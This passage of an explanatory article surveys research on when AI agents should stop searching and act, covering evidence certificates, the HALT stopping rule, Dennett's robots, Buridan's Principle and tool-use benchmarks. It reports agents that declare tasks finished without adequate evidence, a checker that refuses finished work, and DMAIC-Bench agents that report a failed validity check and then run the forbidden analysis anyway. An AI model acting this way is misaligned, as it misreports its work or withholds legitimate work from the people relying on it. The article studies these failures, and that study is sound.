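In the sales example, the agent would cite three reports and claim that the total is their sum. The program would find that the March report has the wrong year, reject the certificate and return the reason to the agent. The agent could then search again.

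Liu tested this with Gemini 2.5 Flash on synthetic data tasks. Some runs started with all the evidence needed and others with evidence missing or flawed. Liu compared the method with an existing controller, which used a critic with permissive shortcuts, and with a language model that read the full record of the run.

| Method | Stopped too early (of 66 unfinished starts) | Refused finished work (of 66 finished starts) | Completed with proper support (of 132) |
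|---|---|---|---|
| Existing controller | 40 | 0 | 92 |
| Language model reading the full record | 18 | 21 | 64 |
| Certificate | 0 | 0 | 97 |

The zeros are less impressive than they look because most of the flaws were of kinds the program was designed to catch. The last column is more informative. All 66 finished starts passed under both the controller and the certificate, so 26 of the controller's proper completions and 31 of the certificate's came from unfinished starts. The certificate prevented 40 premature endings but led to only five more completed tasks. Most of the other runs ended without an accepted answer, which is still an improvement if a wrong answer does more harm than none. The certificate used about 4,650 more tokens per run than the controller, costing a quarter of a cent.

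Liu also tested cases where an agent repeats a call even though another way forward exists. With a check for alternatives, the system let the agent continue, but without it, the system wrongly declared the agent stuck in all 36 cases.

### Stopping when the evidence covers the question

A certificate can only block an agent from finishing. *HALT* (Roh and Han, 2026) uses a similar idea to make an agent stop searching as well. Its software breaks a question into the facts needed to answer it. After each search, a small trained model compares the new sentences with each fact and labels the match as full, partial or absent. The search ends when every fact has a full match. In the sales example, last year's March report should count as a partial match at best, so the search would continue.

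They tested it on questions that need several facts, with two small Qwen2.5 models as search agents. The 3-billion-parameter agent used its whole search budget on 78 to 88% of questions. The 7-billion-parameter agent nearly always stopped by itself, but on 51 to 79% of questions it stopped before it had evidence for every fact. For the larger agent, they therefore used the same test in reverse, to make it keep searching.

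| Questions | Fewer searches, small agent, facts from human annotations | Fewer searches, small agent, facts generated by a model | Accuracy gain from continuing, larger agent, generated facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 45% | 18% | 7.1 points |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 37% | 17% | 2.8 points |
| MuSiQue | 20% | 2% | 3.6 points |

The small agent's accuracy changed by no more than 1.5 points. The middle column is the realistic case, since a new question has no annotations. Its savings are much smaller because the generated facts were often wrong or incomplete. The gains from continuing suggest that stopping too early was the more serious problem for the larger agent. On the HotpotQA questions where it had stopped too early, continuing until the evidence was complete (or the budget ran out) doubled its accuracy from 16% to 32%. Always using the whole budget gave 31%, so most of the gain came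 from the extra searching, and the stopping test mainly avoided unnecessary searches.

In these tests, the right evidence was always in a small collection. When the small agent searched all of Wikipedia for HotpotQA questions, HALT found complete evidence for only 6.4% of them, so it saved very little. The agent was right on 39% of those questions, compared with 11% overall, so HALT's result is a useful sign of which answers to trust.

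HALT suits an agent that answers many varied questions, because a model can generate the list of facts, though with some mistakes. Liu's method is stricter and suits routine tasks for which someone can write exact requirements once and reuse them. Neither method weighs the effort of another search against the harm from a mistake. A designer can only make the requirements more or less demanding, for example by asking for two sources for each figure.

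Both methods need another way to end a run when the evidence doesn't exist. If the company hasn't published its March report, the agent can't truthfully write a certificate that passes or complete the list by searching, so it will continue until it reaches a step limit or the harness lets it report that the figure is missing. If the item on the list is just "March sales", without a year, both checks could accept last year's figure.

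## Whether greater intelligence settles when to act

If a sufficiently intelligent agent always knew when to stop exploring, designers could wait for better models instead of using search limits, certificates or penalties for searching. There is a strong claim against this, that no amount of intelligence can determine when to act, and a much weaker one, that being good at tasks does not by itself make an agent good at knowing when to stop.

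The strong claim covers every possible agent, so it has to be judged by argument. Measurements can support or undermine the weak claim, which is about the agents people actually build. The weak claim could be false even if the strong claim is true, because each improvement at coding or research might also happen to make agents better at judging when to stop exploring.

### Equal beliefs, different goals

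An agent can form accurate beliefs and reason well from them without knowing how much it would lose by a mistake or how long it can wait. The agent that was 95% sure could rename files at once but had to check before deleting the database, because a mistake there would lose more. Deadlines matter in a similar way. Suppose two investors ask copies of the same model whether a company's accounts look sound. Both copies have read the same filings and are 90% sure that they do. An audit report comes out next week, but one investor has to bid this afternoon and the other next month. The first copy should answer now, and the second should probably wait for the report.

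To judge when to act, an agent needs information about someone's goals as well as intelligence. The best reply is that a capable agent can infer stakes and deadlines from its instructions and surroundings. The investor may mention the auction, and a database called "test" is probably safe to delete. Better models should pick up more of these clues, but sometimes the information isn't there.

Suppose an agent is 90% sure of an answer. A right answer gains 10 points, and a perfect check subtracts 3. A mistake subtracts 10 points for a casual user and 200 for a professional user.

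| | Casual user | Professional user |
|---|---|---|
| Answer at once | 8 | −11 |
| Check first | 6 | 6 |

If the two kinds of user are equally common and send exactly the same message, the agent can't tell which it is dealing with. Always checking is worth 6 points on average, while always answering at once is worth −1.5. If asking the user how much the answer matters subtracts half a point, asking is worth 6.5, so the agent should ask. An intelligent enough agent can work this out, but it still needs the user to tell it how much the answer matters.

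Strong models already stop at different points. *You Know What I Mean* (2026) describes a test in which agents search for something a person has referred to in conversation. In that test, Gemini 3 Flash searched longer and did better, while Claude Opus 4.7 used its tools more efficiently and was slightly less accurate. A user who pays for every search might reasonably prefer Claude's behavior.

This argument establishes a limited form of the strong claim, since no stopping point is right without a goal. It leaves open whether an intelligent agent that knows its goal could always find the right stopping point.

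### Deciding how long to decide

Deciding how long to deliberate also takes deliberation. The statistician Leonard Savage noted in 1967 that, according to expected utility theory, someone who bets on a remote digit of π has to compute it, even if the computation costs more than the prize. Weighing the benefits of further thought against the time and effort it takes doesn't remove the problem, because that calculation also requires thought, as does deciding whether to do it.

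Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, examined this regress. Suppose an agent can take either $100 or a sum that is $0 if a certain 500-digit number is prime and $200 if it isn't. The agent could guess, or test the number on a computer. It may not know how long the test takes, so it could first buy a book about algorithms, but then it has to decide whether the book is worth the price. Each way of reducing the agent's uncertainty adds an option with its own uncertainty.

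Lipman asked whether this expansion ever closes. Let $O$ be a set of options, $U(O)$ the agent's uncertainty about them, and $D(U(O))$ everything it could do given that uncertainty, including ways of reducing it. A closed set satisfies

$$O = D(U(O)).$$

Repeating the expansion once for every whole number doesn't generally produce such a set. At each level, the agent can investigate only its uncertainty about lower levels, and even together, the levels leave out procedures that draw on infinitely many of them. Lipman proved that the expansion does close if it continues far enough beyond the whole numbers. So it is consistent to describe an agent as having limited rationality and still choosing the option it thinks best.

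The theorem rules out a possible contradiction, but it doesn't show that the agent will stop at a good time. Only the theorist carries out the expansion, and the proof gives no method for constructing the closed set for a particular agent. It also takes the agent's first impressions as given, however mistaken they are. An agent that badly underestimates the value of further thought will stop too early, even though it is choosing what looks best to it.

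In practice, a learned or built-in rule ends the regress. *JET* (2026) describes how to train one for agents that answer questions about code. The developers take a recorded run and make the agent answer several times after each step. They find the earliest step at which its answers score highest, cut the run off there, and add a short rationale for stopping. After training on such examples, the agent decides when to answer without the reference answers used for scoring. The developers have done much of the deliberation about stopping in advance, and the learned rule may not suit very different questions.

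Higher levels of the regress also tend to matter less. Suppose choosing a poor amount of thinking would waste at most 1 point. Planning how long to think can then gain at most 1 point, so an agent that would lose 2 points by planning should skip it. The agent needs only rough estimates of these numbers, but it can't get all of them by deliberating further, so some part of every stopping decision is not itself the result of deliberation. That part may still be very good, and a more intelligent agent may learn a better one.

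### Dennett's robots

Even an agent with a clear goal and accurate beliefs can fail to recognize in time which of its beliefs matters. *Cognitive Wheels* (Dennett, 1984) illustrates this with three imaginary robots. The first, R1, learns that its spare battery is in a room with a time bomb. The battery is on a wagon, so R1 pulls the wagon out, but the bomb is on the wagon too. R1 knew this but failed to see that pulling out the wagon would also bring out the bomb.

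Its designers build R1D1, which works out the side effects of its plans. The bomb explodes just after R1D1 proves that pulling out the wagon won't change the color of the walls. They then build R2D1, which separates relevant consequences from irrelevant ones. The sorting also takes too long, and the bomb goes off while R2D1 sits outside the room, adding thousands of irrelevant consequences to a list of things to ignore.

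Better knowledge would not have saved these robots. Dennett imagines that R1D1 has a perfect probability for every effect of its actions. It believes, for example, that there is a 0.999996 chance that the room will contain no live elephants and a 0.997 chance that the bomb will stay on the wagon. It still has to pick out the fact about the bomb from everything else it knows. Dennett concludes that a robot needs to be a system that "genuinely ignores most of what it knows". By contrast, the small model that matched the optimal policy in 94% of three-box games was given only a few numbers, all of them relevant.

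Learning what is relevant solves much of this problem. Training shapes which parts of a language model's input affect what it writes next, so it can mention the bomb without first listing every consequence of moving the wagon and ruling out the useless ones. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) suggests that values do something comparable in living things, acting as filters that make an animal notice dangers and opportunities and largely ignore neutral background. If that is right, relevance depends on what the agent wants, so Dennett's puzzle, which philosophers call the frame problem, can't be solved without goals.

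It is hard to test how far language models have solved the frame problem. In *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems*, Oka (2025) gave 13 models a written task based on the problem. Written tasks are easier than the robots' situation in one important way, because the writer has already left out nearly everything irrelevant.

Models still make versions of the robots' mistakes. *ProRAC* (2025) found that older language models sometimes overlooked the indirect effects of an action, as R1 did. *LUCA* (2026), which has models run experiments on simulated organisms of different sizes, reports a failure more like R1D1's. It left Claude Opus out of the test of larger organisms because, on the largest, the model's reasoning filled the whole output limit before it made any tool call. A higher limit might have helped, but the other models managed to act within the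 existing one.

Learning what is relevant therefore largely explains how a machine can act in time without examining everything. But the machine can't be sure that what it ignores is unimportant without examining it. More intelligence should make it miss important things less often.

### Buridan's Principle

In an old philosophical puzzle, a donkey stands exactly halfway between two bales of hay and starves because it has no reason to prefer either. Lamport (1984) argued in *Buridan's Principle* that something like this can happen to any physical decision-maker.

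Suppose the bales are at positions 0 and 1, and let $A_t(x)$ be the donkey's position after $t$ seconds if it starts at $x$. A donkey that starts at a bale stays there, so $A_t(0) = 0$ and $A_t(1) = 1$. If a tiny change in the starting position can make only a tiny change in the later one, $A_t(x)$ can't jump from 0 to 1 and must pass through the values in between. So however large $t$ is, there are starting positions from which the donkey is still between the bales after $t$ seconds. More generally, no mechanism can guarantee a choice between separate options within a fixed time if the choice depends on a continuous input.

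The proof makes no assumption about how the donkey decides, so a more intelligent donkey has the same problem. A default rule doesn't remove it either. A driver at a railway crossing might resolve to wait whenever it is unclear whether there is time to cross, but then has to decide whether it is unclear. Random disturbances are as likely to prolong a driver's hesitation as to end it.

Long delays can still be made extremely improbable. Suppose an agent's preference starts at a random strength between 0 and 1, doubles every second, and leads to a choice when it reaches 1. The chance that the agent is still undecided after $t$ seconds is $2^{-t}$, which is about one in a thousand after 10 seconds and one in a billion after 30. Engineers use the same idea when a computer has to detect whether a signal from another device has arrived. They give the circuit a little extra time to settle, which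 makes a failure to settle much rarer than other kinds of failure.

Extra time helps only if waiting is safe. In the same example, an agent with two seconds to get off a railway track has a 25% chance of still being undecided when the train comes. A driver heading for a tree can avoid the risk of deciding too late by braking first and then taking as long as needed to choose a side.

The principle also depends on continuity. *Why You Can't Build an Arbiter* notes that some reasonable models combining continuous and discrete quantities allow a device that always decides reliably. Lamport points out that most steps inside a digital computer start from inputs that are clearly 0 or 1. The problem arises where the computer meets the outside world, for example in the timing of a signal. Greater intelligence can't overcome Buridan's Principle, but a software agent that can wait a few moments has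 little reason to worry about it.

### Knowing that a tool is unnecessary and using it anyway

The weak claim needs evidence about actual models. Tool calls provide some, because deciding whether to use a calculator or a search engine is a small version of deciding whether to explore.

*Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (Cheng, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four small open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, use tools when they need them. Each model first tried 4,000 arithmetic problems and 817 factual questions ten times each without tools. If a model got a question wrong at least once, the researchers counted a tool as necessary for that model on that question. They then offered the model a calculator or a search tool and recorded whether it used the tool.

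The models made the wrong choice on 27 to 54% of the arithmetic problems and 31 to 42% of the factual questions, but they erred in different directions. Qwen3-8B made an unnecessary call on 38% of the arithmetic problems and missed a necessary one on only 3.5%, while Llama-3.2-3B missed a necessary call on 39%.

To find out why, Cheng and colleagues trained one probe to predict from a model's internal state whether it needed a tool, and another to predict whether it would call one. In most of the mismatches they traced, the first probe was right and the model did the opposite. They then let the first probe control the tool calls on new questions. Qwen3-8B's mismatches fell from 42% to 9% on arithmetic and from 30% to 20% on factual questions.

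So the models contained useful information about their own limits that they didn't use. It is less clear that they *knew* their limits, because the probe learned from labeled examples how to read that information and the models had no such training. The definition of necessity is also strict, since a model that gets a sum right nine times out of ten still counts as needing the calculator. A model also loses nothing by using the calculator unnecessarily.

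Measuring a model's payoff avoids having to interpret a probe's reading. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) compares the payoff a model could get by acting on its beliefs with the payoff it actually gets, and finds a gap even when the model has stated those beliefs in words. Deb and Krishnan used a similar check in their stock-management test, where the reference program saw the same observations as the models and so could not do better merely by having more information.

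In *From Knowing to Acting*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 1,076 tasks. Some required tools and others, such as translation, did not. In one test, the model listed the tools it would need without starting the task. In another, it did the task with tools available. The table covers the 398 tasks that required no tool.

| Model | Said no tool was needed | Used no tool | Tasks passed |
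|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94% | 59% | 61% |
| GPT-5.5 | 68% | 33% | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, no reasoning | 29% | 23% | 88% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, reasoning | 45% | 14% | 96% |
| Qwen3-max | 13% | 19% | 96% |

Li and colleagues conclude that using tools and refraining from them are partly independent abilities. With reasoning turned on, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was better at recognizing that it didn't need a tool, but it used tools more often. GPT-5.5 passed many more tasks than GPT-5 but was worse at recognizing that no tool was needed and at refraining from using one.

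The last two columns also show that, across the 18 models, those that used tools more often generally passed more of these tasks. Some of the calls labeled unnecessary may therefore have helped. Li and colleagues labeled each task once for all models, so a tool could count as unnecessary even for a model that did better with it. Cheng and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring what each model can do alone. The two studies are therefore better evidence that models don't act on their own judgments than that they waste effort.

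### Stronger models and better stopping

Restraint matters more when continuing would produce a worthless result. *DMAIC-Bench* (Peng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) contains 97 tasks in which an agent analyzes industrial data and must stop or change course if an earlier check fails. For example, the agent has to check the measuring instrument before comparing batches of parts, because the comparison is invalid if the instrument accounts for more than 30% of the variation in the measurements. Each such decision has a counterpart in which the check passes and the agent should go ahead.

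Thirteen models, including Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5, decided correctly 92% of the time when they should have gone ahead, but 19% of the time when they should not have. In 174 of the errors, the agent reported the correct result of the check and then ran the analysis it ruled out. In the paired tasks of Liu and colleagues, the agents that abstained too rarely showed a smaller gap in the same direction, at 21 percentage points.

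The 19% makes the agents look worse than they were, because running a forbidden analysis counted as an error even if the agent didn't use the result. Experts who reviewed a sample of reports estimated that the agents acted on invalid evidence at 47% of the points where they should have held back (interval 31% to 61%). The ordinary instructions left out that a justified stop would count as completing the task. When the researchers added this, Claude Fable 5.1's share of correct decisions to hold back rose from 17% to 44%, and it went ahead correctly as often as before. The highest-scoring agent improved from 23% to 79%, but its accuracy when it should have gone ahead fell from 82% to 67%. The other 12 models remained below 50%.

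Ability seems to help a little. The two models with the lowest overall scores were also the worst at holding back, although the overall score partly depends on these decisions. Among the other 11 models, the share of correct decisions to hold back ranged from 17% to 25% under the ordinary instructions, so being better at the analysis made little difference.

Other studies find clearer advantages for stronger models. *EdgeBench* (2026) tested five models on long tasks with feedback. The stronger agents kept their best solution, made focused changes and undid those that failed, while weaker ones often kept exploring broadly after the feedback had ruled out a direction. Claude Opus 4.8 had the best final results, although it submitted less often than GPT-5.5. In *AdaExploreBench* (2026), where the environment changes during the task, stronger models made fewer and less serious mistakes. But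 every model scored below 70%, and exploring more didn't reliably improve results. On Park and colleagues' hidden maps, models that made fewer exploration errors also succeeded more often.

These results are compatible with the weak claim. Many tasks require an agent to explore well, so measures of task skill already include some skill at exploring. The weak claim is more plausible for stopping once the agent has learned enough, or for recognizing when it should not act at all, because ordinary task scores often don't give credit for either. Zhang and colleagues found partial success even there. Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes left a failing source because of the evidence, while the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 hardly ever did.

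More thinking also doesn't reliably make up for a missing skill. *CausalGame* (2026) tested 30 models on finding hidden causes and found no consistent benefit from more reasoning. Agents may also fail to combine separate skills. In *Mind2Act World* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), the strongest agent succeeded in 53% of robot tasks that mainly tested memory and reasoning, 39% of those that mainly tested physical control, and only 12% of those that combined the two, where the outcome of each action determined what to do next. If the combined tasks had required only one success of each kind, and the two were independent, the rate would have been about 21%. The combined tasks had more steps, which may explain part of the shortfall. Like those tasks, a good stopping decision requires using the outcome of one action to choose the next.

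Comparing different models can't fully settle the weak claim, because they differ in training as well as ability. If a new model is better at choosing when to stop exploring, that may be because its developers trained it to do so. A cleaner test is to train one model only on tasks and see whether its exploration improves. Ye and colleagues did something close to this with Qwen3-4B, which became much better at tasks but worse at exploring when it had no task.
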